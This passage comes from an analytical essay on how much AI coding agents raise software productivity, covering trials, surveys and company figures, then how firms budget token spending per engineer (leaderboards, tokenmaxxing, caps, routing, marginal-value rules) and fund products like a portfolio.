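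The cube in the formula corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another, and zero means it can't at all. With an elasticity of 0.5, the cube and the cube root disappear and the formula becomes Amdahl's law with *p* = 0.75, under which unlimited code could raise the next stage's output fourfold. With the fitted elasticity of 0.25, unlimited code could raise that output only 1.59 times, because extra code is a poor substitute for the people who review and assemble it.

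The close fit is less impressive than it looks, since the model has two adjustable numbers and only five results to match. The model also underestimates the effect of agents on releases. Given a 741% increase in lines of code, it predicts about 9% more releases, but the measured increase was 20%. Demirer and colleagues think this is because agents also help with later stages, for example by summarizing changes for the reviewer. If so, the gap between growth in code and growth in releases could narrow as agents take over more of those stages.

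The study covers only public projects, so it misses most software that companies write for themselves or sell. *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*, by the vendor Faros AI, reports figures from inside companies. Developers using AI merged 98% more pull requests and completed 21% more tasks, but their organizations' delivery measures stayed flat.

### Whether anyone uses the new software

Demirer and colleagues also counted new apps in several online stores. Apple's App Store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. After a long decline, new apps on Google Play recovered from 42,000 a month to about 60,000.

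Total use of new apps did not rise as more were released. The total number of ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months was flat or falling in all three stores. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

The researchers conclude that the extra apps have not served users better by catering to unusual tastes. This seems too strong, because the number of apps that attract users can rise even as their share falls. If monthly releases doubled from 45,000 to 90,000 while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number of apps with at least ten ratings would still rise from 9,450 to 12,600. The flat totals do show that the new apps together attracted no more use than earlier ones. The researchers can't tell whether this is because the apps are worse or because people's attention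 is limited. A year may also be too short for users to find the good apps.

### Trials that time developers

In a randomized trial, chance determines who uses AI for which task, so busy periods and skill should balance out. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers list 246 tasks from their own projects, then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

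This result is now mostly of historical interest because the tools have changed greatly. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. The intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so both include zero.

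METR considers even these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made refusing easier. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

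Suppose, for example, that a developer has eight two-hour tasks that AI shortens by 5%, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. AI cuts the total for all nine tasks from 36 hours to about 17, a saving of 52%. If the developer withholds the long task from the trial, the measured saving is 5%.

The blogger TFD (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found a speedup of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This suggests that developers can partly predict where AI helps, and that the tasks they withheld would have raised the average speedup.

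Tasks are also harder to time when people use agents. Several participants worked on something else while an agent ran, so they couldn't easily say how long the first task had taken. METR is now considering shorter, more intensive trials and trials in which everyone does the same fixed tasks.

Speed also depends on what the developer needs to learn. In a trial that Anthropic reported in January 2026, engineers solved a task with an unfamiliar software library. Those with AI were slightly faster than those without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also scored 17% lower on a quiz about the library afterwards, according to Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time*.

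### What developers and companies report

Surveys are easier to run than trials, and they usually find larger gains. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, how much AI helped them. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. METR also asked in three ways how much AI raised the value of their work, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times.

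METR suspects that even the lower numbers are too high. Its own staff, who know how badly people estimated their speed in the first trial, gave the lowest answers of any group. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work from two of them, and judged that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, so the sample may also overrepresent people with strong opinions about AI.

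Other surveys disagree on whether the time saved is rising or falling. In Atlassian's 2026 survey, the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). In *AI in engineering*, from DX, a company that sells productivity measurement, developers report larger savings every quarter. Atlassian's respondents may have come to take AI for granted and compare it with last year's tools instead of with working by hand, since the tools are unlikely to have become much worse for them.

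DORA, a research program at Google, collected nearly 5,000 survey responses about whole teams for its *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025). Respondents who used AI more reported that their teams delivered more software, but that more of it needed repair. The analyst firm RedMonk (2025) points out that a year earlier, DORA had found less delivery among heavier users of AI. DORA found the extra repairs in both years.

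DORA's newest report, from May 2026, covers the return on investment in AI and describes a dip in productivity for the first one to three months before output climbs, according to *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), from the podcast DevOps Paradox. In the report's model, the share of changes that fail rises from 5% to 6%, according to the blog post *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026). At those rates, a team that goes from 100 changes a month to 200 would have 12 failures a month instead of five.

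The same post also reports 242% more incidents per pull request and nearly 60% more incidents per month. Both figures could be true of the same teams only if those teams merged less than half as many pull requests a month as before, so the figures probably describe different groups.

Other researchers have found drawbacks that don't show up in the amount of code produced. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) cites one study in which open-source projects with an AI assistant received more contributions but needed more coordination, and another in which developers sped up at first, but the code became more complex and stayed that way.

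### Code volume at AI companies

Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude writes over 80% of the code the company merges, and that the company produces eight times as much code per engineer as in 2024. Both figures describe the amount of code, the first of the four measures.

The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of productivity on its own. If agents wrote 80% of the code and the total stayed the same, engineers would type less but the company would produce no more. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Who is using AI to code?* that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States but had raised code contributions by only 3.6%. Their data predate the spread of coding agents.

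If code per engineer is eight times the 2024 level and Claude writes exactly 80% of it, the amount written by people is still 1.6 times the 2024 total per engineer. This is hard to believe, so Claude's share is probably well above 80%, or the two figures count different things. If people now write half as much code per engineer as the 2024 total, Claude's share would be about 94%.

Neither figure measures how many products or features Anthropic released, how often they failed, or what customers gained from them. In Demirer and colleagues' study, developers who adopted interactive agents changed 8.4 times as many lines as the developers they were matched with, close to Anthropic's eightfold increase, but released 1.2 times as often. Anthropic may turn code into products better than those developers do, since it has unusual access to its own models and engineers who know them well, but its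 code figures can't establish this.

Google's chief executive said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous fall, and that engineers approved it. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) compares this with a Sonar survey in which respondents put the share at 42% for 2025. Sonar's question included code that AI had "significantly assisted", so the two figures can't be compared directly.

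Epoch AI, a research group, tried to measure effort instead of volume in OpenAI's public Codex repository by having three AI models estimate how long each merged pull request would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. Among 41 core contributors, 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026 contained work estimated at more than 24 hours, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently. The estimates are also rough, since the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest for a typical pull request.

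### Why the studies disagree

The results differ partly because the studies cover different periods. METR's first trial ended in June 2025. In Demirer and colleagues' data, the gain among early adopters of Claude Code was stable for months, then rose sharply when a new model, Opus 4.5, came out that November. The developers in that data had all adopted their tools by the end of 2025, and both METR trials used tools from that year, so none of these results describes the models of late 2026. The current effect on coding speed is probably larger. The effect on releases depends on how much of the work that follows coding the newer models take over.

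The age of the code may also matter, because an agent in a new project has fewer old decisions to work around. Orbital's newer codebase, built around its harness, had about three times the output per person of its older one. But METR's second trial doesn't clearly support this explanation. Its new recruits, some of whom had newer and smaller projects, gained less than the returning developers, though the difference could be chance.

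Results also depend heavily on how researchers measure them. In METR's first trial, developers' own estimates of how AI affected their speed were about 40 percentage points more favorable than the measured effect. Timing tasks also has problems when people run several agents at once, and it doesn't show whether a task was worth doing.

The choice of participants can bias the results in either direction. METR's second trial lost many enthusiasts, which probably made AI look less useful. Demirer and colleagues studied people who had chosen to adopt a tool. Those people may benefit more than others would, so a company that made everyone use agents might see smaller gains.

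### What executives expect and what engineers see

Participants at the Thoughtworks retreat concluded that the gap between executives' and engineers' expectations was a bigger risk than any technical limitation. They said boards and chief executives make large, fast bets based on vendors' demonstrations and their own experience of using AI to write reports. Engineers, they said, see productivity gains too, but also a growing list of unsolved problems with verification, security and governance.

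This is an impression shared by senior technologists, executives and consultants, not a measurement, and Thoughtworks sells advice on such problems. But the research suggests how the gap could arise. A demonstration shows an agent writing code, where the gains are largest, and leaves out most of the review, testing and decisions that follow. An executive who hears that engineers produce eight times as much code might plan for eight times as many features. For the 100-hour feature, making coding eight times faster would shorten the whole process by about a quarter, if review took no longer than before.

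Some managers are closer to the work. In Atlassian's survey, engineering leaders reported spending more time than developers did on managing and correcting AI output, according to InfoQ. The gap may therefore be widest between the people who approve the budget and everyone who works with the output.

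## How much computing an engineer may spend

Whoever approves a company's AI budget also has to decide how much each engineer may use. The question hardly mattered at one startup in late 2025, when it spent about $200 a month on each of its seven developers, but six months later it was spending about $3,000 a month on each. The founder gave these figures to Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers. In the spring of 2026, Orosz collected accounts from 15 companies in *The Pulse*, and many of them described bills growing much faster than planned.

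### Tokens on the scale of a salary

StrongDM, where agents write software that no person reads, has one of the highest targets. Justin McCarthy's rule is that a team's software factory has room for improvement if the team has spent less than $1,000 per engineer on tokens that day. Over 250 working days, that comes to $250,000 per engineer. Karp's *Vibe Spending* quotes Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, as saying he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 in tokens.

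A founder who spoke to Orosz put an engineer's cash pay at $200,000 to $400,000 a year. StrongDM's target would cost more than the pay of an engineer at the bottom of that range. Most reported spending is far lower. The table converts some of it to yearly amounts, assuming 250 working days or 50 weeks a year.

| Who | Spending per person | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| StrongDM's target | $1,000 a day | $250,000 |
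| Some developers at a financial technology company | $500 a day | $125,000 |
| Heavy users at an infrastructure company | Up to about $1,000 a week | $50,000 |
| The startup with seven developers | $3,000 a month | $36,000 |
| Salesforce's expected minimum for engineers, April 2026 | $170 a month | $2,040 |
| Average employee at technology and media companies, May 2026 | $66.29 a month | $795 |

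The last figure comes from the payments company Ramp and includes employees who never write code. The $125,000 figure is probably too high, since developers who spend $500 on a busy day may not spend that much every day. At the other extreme, a games studio in Orosz's sample had not rolled out Claude Code because $200 a month per developer seemed too expensive.

Bills have risen even though tokens have become cheaper. Fortune (2026) reported in June that analysts at the consultancy Bain found the cost of a token halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while consumption grew by 450%. With 5.5 times the consumption at half the price, the total bill was 2.75 times as high. The analysts attribute this partly to companies moving to each new model instead of keeping the savings, and partly to agents using more tokens per request. People also hand over bigger jobs once they believe an agent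 can finish them.

The blogger theahura, who advises teams on AI, adds a technical reason in *Agentics / Tech Things* (2026), arguing that using more tokens on a task now generally improves the result. McCarthy noticed this change in late 2024.

Hale (2026), in *'Token discipline will not emerge through developer choice alone'*, reports a forecast that AI coding costs will overtake developers' salaries by 2028. Allwork.Space attributes the forecast to the research firm Gartner. Even at the startup, spending would have to grow more than fivefold to reach $200,000 per developer. The startup's spending grew faster than that over the previous six months, but many companies have since begun to hold spending down.

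### Leaderboards and tokenmaxxing

At first, companies worried that engineers were using AI too little. Shopify built a leaderboard of token use in 2025, the first that Orosz knows of. Shopify's head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, wanted to celebrate the people at the top of it, but he also asked them what they were spending the money on.

Other companies copied the leaderboard, but not always the questions. Microsoft has had one since January 2026, Orosz reported in an earlier issue of *The Pulse*. A fairly new engineer there, worried about job security, admitted to raising their token count by asking an agent about things already in the documentation, having it prototype features that nobody would build, and giving it work that was faster to do by hand. Engineers call this tokenmaxxing, which means using as many tokens as possible, often because an employer counts or rewards token use.

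Meta became the usual example. In early April, The Information reported on an internal leaderboard of token use that covered more than 85,000 employees and gave top users titles such as "Token Legend". Employees had used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days. Engineers told Orosz that people near the top produced throwaway work and that careless AI-written code seemed to have caused some outages. A friend of theahura's at Meta kept two agents talking to each other all day to raise her token count.

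Orosz calculates that Meta's tokens would have cost $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, or about $15 per million tokens. This looks too high. *Our AI agent experience*, a Fortune commentary by Cohen and Joe Mohen (2026), gives a price of $2 to $8 per million. At those prices the tokens would cost $120 million to $480 million, still roughly $1,400 to $5,700 per employee for the month. Orosz himself thinks Meta gets a discount and may have paid little more than $100 million. Nobody outside the company knows how much of the spending was waste.

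Salesforce showed its engineers a minimum spending level instead of a ranking. A small program on their computers compared their spending with the expected $100 on Claude Code and $70 on Cursor, another coding tool. Engineers could also look up any colleague's spending. Some found out the average, then had an agent build things unrelated to their work until their own spending was slightly above it.

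Executives may simply have chosen a bad measure. theahura thinks they encouraged waste on purpose, because respected senior engineers refused to try the tools and nothing gentler had worked. Congdon, in an essay on the cost of coding agents, writes that leaders saw engineers using AI too little and overcorrected. A long-serving engineer at Meta suspects the company wanted records of people working with agents to train its own coding model. The need to get engineers started could explain a short campaign, but it doesn't justify leaving the leaderboard up once nearly everyone used AI. Shopify also got people to experiment while checking what the heaviest users were doing.

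McCarthy's rule has the same weakness as a leaderboard, since a team can spend $1,000 a day on runs that produce nothing. This weakness matters less in a three-person team where everyone can see what the others' agents are doing.

### Budget overruns and caps

Meta took its leaderboard down within days of the report. Around the same time, Uber became the best-known case of overspending. Orosz (2026), in the April 16 issue of *The Pulse*, reported that Uber had used up its AI budget for the year in three months, while TechCrunch's *The token bill comes due* says it did so by April. Either way, Uber was spending at least three times as fast as planned. According to Wagner's *Return on Tokens (ROT)*, one of Uber's top executives said in May that the link between AI use and finished features "is not there yet".

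Some of the increase came from pricing changes, as vendors moved more customers from fixed-price subscriptions to paying by the token. A Priceline employee told TechCrunch that a routine renewal with Cursor was four to five times as expensive as before. The software company Pylon faced a cost of $1.4 million as it neared 150 employees on its Anthropic plan, the point at which its bill would more than triple.

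Business Insider covered this change in a series called "The Great Coding Reset". One article in the series, Chandonnet (2026), *AI token costs are forcing companies to rethink how they hire*, reports that companies went from encouraging use to limiting it within weeks. By mid-June, Coinbase and Walmart had set caps, Amazon had closed its leaderboard, and Pylon was setting ceilings for some employees outside engineering. A summary of the series by The News International, *AI is reshaping software engineering, here's what developers say* (2026), dates the start of tokenmaxxing to early May and the move to cost control to June, but Meta had already closed its leaderboard by early May.

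At the end of June, Huang, Brookhart and Patel (2026) reported in *TokenBudgeting* on conversations with more than 50 companies that buy AI. They found that budgets had become normal, although companies did not agree on an amount. They consider the stories about Meta and Uber overstated, because they did not find the same bad incentives elsewhere. Orosz's sample only partly fits these findings. About half of his companies had chosen not to limit spending and were starting to measure what they got for it, but one healthcare company still ran a leaderboard and wanted its engineers to spend more.

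Microsoft later limited its engineers' spending and told them that maximizing AI use was not the aim. 404 Media's *Microsoft Tells Engineers ‘Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For’* calls it one of the last major companies to do so. In a November memo, Salesforce set monthly budgets of $100 to $1,000, depending on the role, for staff in sales, customer success and services. A pilot team stayed under its budget, according to Business of GTM's *Salesforce Memo Sets AI Token Budgets of $100 to $1,000* (2026).

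### Cheaper models and routing

A company can also reduce the cost of each request, most simply by changing the default model. One company with more than 10,000 employees starts its coding tool with a cheaper model every time, so developers who want the expensive one have to select it again. Another told Orosz that a new default had cut its costs by 30%.

Routing means choosing a model for each request. A router might send "rename this column in the invoice export" to a cheap model and "find out why totals are sometimes wrong" to an expensive one. The choice can come from fixed rules, from a small model that judges the difficulty, or from the engineer. Pike, in *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents*, doubts that outside companies will build better routers than the model developers, and for now recommends combining automatic routing with human judgment. Pike also advises using fewer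 tokens with any model, by sending less context at each step and organizing the code so that an agent finds things sooner.

A cheaper model saves money only if it doesn't create too much extra work. Suppose it costs $1 per task instead of $10, and each additional failure takes an hour of an engineer's time, worth $150. The saving is $9 per task, so the cheaper model breaks even if it fails on 6 more tasks in every 100 than the expensive one. An online retailer in Orosz's sample forbids its developers from coding with anything below Claude Opus 4.7 because, according to its head of engineering, a slight error in the live product would lead to hours of work. When a test can check the result in seconds, a failure takes little time to catch, and the cheaper model is usually the better first choice.

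A monthly cap does little against a single run that goes wrong. At one company, an engineer broke the caching that lets an agent reuse earlier calculations and spent about $10,000 in a week. Microsoft points out that a monthly cap acts on a total known only after the run has finished. Its cost-control system, TokenOps, therefore tracks each run and can stop or redirect it while it is running. Shopify cuts off an employee's access if spending jumps within a day, and the employee can restore it if the jump was deliberate. Thawar says the cutoff has also uncovered bugs in Shopify's own systems.

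### When another attempt is worth paying for

Congdon calls tokens an expensive "more productivity" button. A company should keep spending on them until another dollar produces only a dollar of value. Economists call this the marginal rule because it concerns the return on the next dollar. The average return on all the dollars spent so far can be excellent even if the company is wasting its last thousand.

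Suppose fixing a bug in the invoice export is worth $500. Each attempt by an agent costs $10 in tokens and has a 40% chance of success, independent of the other attempts. The engineer decides in advance how many attempts to run in parallel. A second success adds nothing, so an extra attempt is useful only if all the others fail.

| Attempt | Chance that it works and all earlier ones fail | Expected value it adds |
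|---|---|---|
| 1st | 40% | $200 |
| 2nd | 24% | $120 |
| 3rd | 14.4% | $72 |
| 4th | 8.6% | $43 |
| 5th | 5.2% | $26 |
| 6th | 3.1% | $16 |
| 7th | 1.9% | $9 |

If tests can show which attempts worked, the engineer should run six, because a seventh would cost $10 and add only $9 in value. Congdon's essay does not mention the cost of checking. If the engineer has to check every attempt by hand, and this takes $60 of working time, each attempt costs $70 and only three are worth running.

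Cheaper tokens would change the number of attempts worth running much more when tests do the checking than when the engineer does. At $1 an attempt, the engineer should run eleven if tests check the results. Checking by hand brings the cost of each attempt to $61, and the engineer should still run three. A staff engineer at one of Orosz's companies said that some developers spent $500 a day, but code reviews had become the bottleneck.

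The engineer could also run the attempts one at a time, check each and stop at the first success. If the chance of success stays at 40%, another attempt is worth $200 on average and costs $70, however many have failed. The engineer should continue until one works, which takes 2.5 attempts and costs $175 on average. But repeated failures usually suggest that the agent can't do the task at all. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the agent is capable of the repair, in which case each attempt works half the time, and a 20% chance that it will never succeed. The first attempt still has a 40% chance of success, but after four failures the fifth has only a 10% chance. That makes it worth $50, less than the $70 it costs, so the engineer should give up. With automatic checks, the engineer should give up after seven failures.

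The marginal rule also explains why companies that develop AI models can sensibly use more tokens than their customers. Congdon notes that these companies have their own hardware and pay much less than the retail price, though the computing their engineers use is then unavailable for research or paying customers. A company that pays retail prices therefore shouldn't copy the spending of a team like Lopopolo's at OpenAI.

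In practice, nobody knows the 40% or the $500 in advance, and managers look for a measure they can calculate afterwards. Wagner proposes the return on tokens:

*return on tokens = (value of output − cost of tokens) ÷ cost of tokens × 100*

Wagner's formula gives an average return, so it is a poor guide to how much to spend. In the example with automatic checks, one attempt costs $10 and has an expected value of $200, a return of 1,900%. Six attempts cost $60 and have an expected value of $477, a return of 694%. A manager who chose the highest percentage would run one attempt, for an expected gain of $190 instead of the $417 from six. The formula also includes only the cost of tokens. Three attempts checked by hand return about 1,200% by the formula, but 87% once the cost of checking is included.

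The return on tokens is still useful for finding work that isn't worth doing. Wagner describes companies that celebrate building 3,000 agents but discover, when asked, that their fraud-detection agent is right about half the time. Wagner's company, Poetic, sells software that uses AI to write ordinary code for repetitive office work, and that code then runs without using tokens. Using ordinary code where it is good enough is sound advice, but it applies less to software engineers, who already use agents mainly to write code.

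### Ways to divide the money among engineers

A company that limits its total spending on computing needs a rule for dividing it among engineers, and the table lists four. The last column is mostly inferred from how engineers responded to leaderboards, because the rules are too new for good evidence.

| Rule | Who does well under it | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|
| The same cap for everyone | Light users, who never reach it | Using up the remainder before the month ends, or running work through a colleague's account |
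| A budget for each team | Teams whose managers argue well | Exaggerating needs, or spending from the pool before colleagues do |
| More for efficient engineers | People with a lot of measured output per dollar | Choosing tasks that score well and avoiding uncertain ones |
| Free use, with a review of heavy users | People who can explain what they spent | Staying just below the level that leads to a review |

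**Equal caps** are easy to understand and make the bill predictable, but use is very uneven. Cohen reports that Accenture found fewer than 10% of users and workflows accounted for the vast majority of the bill in nearly every case it examined. If ten engineers each get $1,000 a month and eight need only $200, $6,400 goes unspent while the other two run out. One financial company in Orosz's sample planned a limit of around $100 per user, and people used it up in three to five working days.

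Companies let people ask to exceed the cap. Max Christoff, technology chief at the legal software company Everlaw, told Business Insider that asking should be easy for anyone who can use the money well. But handling requests takes time, and Accenture wrote that hundreds arrive every day in some of its systems. If an engineer and a manager each spend 15 minutes on a request, that is $50 to $100 of their time at the pay the founder described, so it makes no sense to request an extra $50 of tokens.

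**Team budgets** let the two heavy users in the example spend what the other eight leave unused, which comes to $4,200 each. The financial company was arranging such a pool with Cursor. One person's mistake can use up the budget for everyone, however. The engineer with the broken caching would have spent the whole team's $10,000 in a week. Some managers now have to pitch for their team's tokens, which Business Insider compares to appearing on the television show "Shark Tank". The money may then go to teams that pitch well instead of teams that would make better use of it.

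**Favoring efficient engineers** is an idea from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Fortune (2026) reported in July that its chief executive, Scott Wu, objects to ranking engineers by the tokens they use and would rather rank them by "how much output they're actually producing". The Information's *Cognition’s Plan to Limit Tokenmaxxing to the Most Efficient Engineers* presents the plan as an addition to caps, cheaper models and routers.

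Such a plan needs a measure of output, and Cognition already has one. *AI should earn its keep* (Wu, 2026) describes how an agent reviews each finished Devin session. The agent first decides whether the session produced anything useful, and a session whose pull requests nobody merged counts as zero. It then estimates how many hours an engineer would have needed to do the same work. If one engineer gets 40 hours of useful work out of $1,000 and another gets 10, the first would have a stronger claim to a larger budget.

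In *Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer*, Cognition compares these estimates with those of engineers at its customers and reports a correlation of 0.74 on a logarithmic scale, with no apparent bias. The estimates therefore account for about 55% of the variation between tasks, so single estimates are rough but a total over many tasks can be fairly accurate. The errors would stop averaging out if budgets depended on the estimates, because an engineer who noticed that the estimator gave generous hours for tidying up tests could do more of it to get a larger budget. The engineers' own estimates may also be wrong, since METR's first trial found that developers misjudged how AI affected their speed.

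Useful hours also don't measure whether the work was worth doing, and Wu acknowledges that they don't replace a calculation of business value. An engineer who gets the most from the first $1,000 won't necessarily get the most from the next. Under the marginal rule, extra money should go where the next dollar does the most good, and that could be with a colleague who has barely started using agents.

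**Reviewing heavy users** means setting a spending level above which the company asks engineers about their work, with the aim of learning from them. Snowflake reportedly does this with engineers who exceed their cap, and Shopify's practice is similar. Thawar has found it more informative to ask who has the highest cost per token than who spent the most overall, because those engineers turned out to be doing interesting, in-depth work. The method depends on a reviewer who understands the work and has time to look at it. Few people would want to explain why they left two agents chatting all day, so review probably discourages plain waste better than a cap does.

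Companies can also restrict which models employees may use. Russ Fradin, whose company Larridin sells software for tracking AI use, compares the best models to a private jet that only a few employees may charter. Such a restriction is easy to enforce, but if access depends on seniority, a junior engineer has to fix a hard bug with a weaker model than a vice president can use to summarize a meeting.

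### The dispute over rationing

In their October commentary in Fortune, Mohen and Cohen argue that companies shouldn't cap employees' AI use, mainly because a company can make up for one quarter's overspending in the next but can't recover from being left behind. They say managers should ask what a finished piece of work costs with and without AI. In their example, an agency quoted $60,000 for a website, and three people who had never built one made it with agents in three days for a few hundred dollars in tokens.

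Since October 1, Accenture has centrally funded $29 a month per person for Claude and charged anything above that to a project. Some employees had been spending $500 to $1,000 a month. Accenture denies that it has set a firm limit. More than 65% of its new business is at fixed prices, so Accenture pays for the extra tokens when one of those projects uses more than expected.

The website is a strong argument against a limit of $29 but a weaker one against limits in general, because many of the budgets that companies give engineers would cover a few hundred dollars. The company also chose to report this success, so a fair test would include projects on which people spent a few hundred dollars and got nothing usable. The comparison should also include the cost of three people for three days, though even at $200,000 a year each, that would add only about $7,200.

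Neely (2026), in *Govern AI value, not the token allowance*, argues that a flat allowance gives too little to people who have learned to use AI well and too much to those who haven't. But Neely also thinks companies lose control of their budgets when they allow unlimited spending without tracking the results, and wants them to find out what each dollar produces before they set a cap.

Supporters of limits can point to the spring of 2026, when many companies spent freely and couldn't say what they had gained. The infrastructure founder in Orosz's sample dismissed people who spend $1,000 a day, StrongDM's target, as "fools" who produce "junk that never ships". The same founder was comfortable with $5,000 a month, because $60,000 a year is small next to an engineer's pay. That comparison can mislead, because the tokens are worth buying only if they bring in more than $60,000 plus the value of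 the time people spend checking what the agents produce.

Both sides may be right about different companies. At the healthcare company with the leaderboard, traffic was growing more than tenfold a year and the same team kept the service running, so heavy spending may have replaced hiring. A company with a long queue of unreviewed changes gains little from generating more. For most companies, a generous limit that people can exceed with a short explanation, plus an automatic stop for runs that go wrong, seems better than a tight cap or no cap. A limit well above what most engineers use will rarely get in their way, and it gives someone a reason to review any use that exceeds it.

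Many of the people who recommend higher spending would profit from it. Nvidia sells the chips that agents run on, and Anthropic and OpenAI sell the tokens. Ken Stillwell, finance chief of the software company Pega, called tokenmaxxing an "incredibly self-serving" story told by AI companies. Max Kan of SemiAnalysis told Business Insider that $10,000 in tokens could probably double the productivity of an employee paid $100,000. He models token use for investors and large data center operators. Cohen runs a company called AI Economics, and Mohen chairs a robotics company.

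The critics have interests too. Wagner sells a product that uses fewer tokens, though OpenAI is among Poetic's investors. Cognition has promised to compensate large customers if Devin delivers less engineering value than they pay for. This gives the company a reason to make Devin efficient, but Cognition measures that value with its own estimator, and the compensation, up to $10 million, is free use of Devin.

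Engineers also gain from a larger allowance, whether or not their employer does. Brock Simon, a former AI adviser at Bain, told Business Insider that restricted access had hurt some people's careers because they fell behind in using the tools. Hale (2026) reports in *A shockingly high number of developers say they would pick unlimited AI* that many developers would choose unlimited access over a 10% raise in 2027. On a salary of $200,000 to $400,000, that raise would be $20,000 to $40,000 a year, about as much as the startup with seven developers was spending per developer.

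## Dividing computing among products

A firm that sets a compute budget for each engineer still has to decide which products get the work. In a conventional firm, the yearly headcount plan mostly settled this, but tokens can move from one product to another in an afternoon. Several writers therefore expect software firms to manage products roughly as an investor manages a portfolio, dividing compute and human attention by expected return and revising the division as results come in. This is mostly a projection. AI laboratories have moved compute between products, but nearly everyone who describes the full method is recommending it rather than reporting that a firm uses it.

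### From managing models to managing a portfolio

The idea that workers would become allocators is older than today's coding agents. In *The Knowledge Economy Is Over. Welcome to the Allocation Economy*, Dan Shipper (2024) described handing the work of summarizing to ChatGPT and only directing and editing the summaries. If this way of working spread, Shipper argued, employers would judge people less by what they know than by how well they allocate resources: choosing which work to do, deciding whether it is good enough, and editing it when it isn't. Even junior employees would become "model managers" who need many of the skills that managers of people need today, such as estimating how long a project will take.

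Shipper extrapolated this prediction from one person's use of a chatbot, in an essay that also advertised a course on ChatGPT. It fits fairly well with the work of engineers who set tasks for several agents. But a model manager divides tasks among models and doesn't decide whether one product should get more money than another.

By 2026, others had applied the idea to whole products. In *TBM 430*, John Cutler, who writes a newsletter under the name cutlefish, sorts software by the value it creates and by its carrying cost, which is what a company pays to change, operate and support it. The examples in the last column are invented.

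| Value | Carrying cost | What Cutler would do | At the accounting company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low so far | Low | Incubate: treat it as a cheap bet | A prototype that reads paper receipts |
| High | Low | Compound: expand it | The invoice export |
| High | High | Refinance: restructure it so that it costs less | An old payroll product where every change takes weeks |
| Low | High | Liquidate: close it | A service that sends invoices by fax |

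Products move between these groups. A successful product starts as a bet, proves its value, becomes expensive to maintain and needs restructuring, and the company eventually closes it. In what Cutler calls the build trap, a team keeps building a product that never proves its value, and a cheap experiment becomes an expensive obligation. AI can speed up any of these movements, including the bad ones. Cutler presents the scheme more as a provocation than a finished framework, and says companies have long thought of software as a portfolio.

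*Going AI Native, From Execution to Governance*, an essay from the venture capital firm The General Partnership, distinguishes between improving existing products and searching for new ones. When a company improves something it already understands, such as the share of password resets that succeed, agents can observe users, propose and make changes, and measure the results, while people set the criteria. When it looks for something new, such as a product that small businesses don't yet know they want, nobody knows what to measure, and people still do most of the thinking. The firm expects the people who search for new products to resemble researchers or venture investors, and those who improve existing ones to resemble editors or portfolio managers. It calls this "highly speculative territory". The essay also describes a much smaller system from experience, in which Claude sorts incoming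 requests and drafts either a short specification or a pull request, and a person decides what to merge.

*Portfolio Management in an Agentic World* (Greisner, 2026) is mainly about the timing of funding decisions. Greisner, who works at LiminalArc, a consultancy that sells advice on this kind of change, argues that agents have made delivery so fast that funding decisions must keep pace, and that companies should drop the annual budget plan. A company that can test an idea in a week but moves money once a year could finish 50 trials before acting on any of them. The argument is therefore sound, but deciding faster helps only if the trials provide good information.

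### One cycle of funding

Suppose the accounting company sets aside $20,000 for new products. It has ten ideas, including a receipt scanner, automatic reminders for customers who pay late, and a forecast of next month's cash. Agents build a prototype of each for about $500 in tokens, and the company offers each prototype to 40 customers for two weeks. The prototypes cost about $5,000 in total, which leaves about $15,000 for the ideas that do well.

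Before any money moves, the company writes down what would end each trial. Brown (2026), in *Decide How It Ends*, calls this a stop rule. It contains a measurable result, a date, and the name of the person who can end the project. The first two come from the writer Annie Duke's idea of "kill criteria". Brown, a consultant, added the name because a threshold does little if nobody has the authority to act on it. The sponsor, the manager who wants the money, signs the rule while asking for it. For the receipt scanner, it might read:

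*Continue only if at least 10 of the 40 customers use the scanner again in the second week. Ana Ruiz decides on May 15.*

Many companies would say they already have stage gates, reviews that a project must pass to get more money. According to Brown, these companies usually set the criteria after committing the money, and often let the team doing the work write them. Without a fixed date, the review also gets postponed.

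If three of the ten prototypes pass on May 15, Ruiz ends the trials of the other seven. The agents working on those seven stop, and the company deletes the prototypes along with any customer data in them. The remaining $15,000 goes to the three that passed, for more development and a larger trial with a new stop rule.

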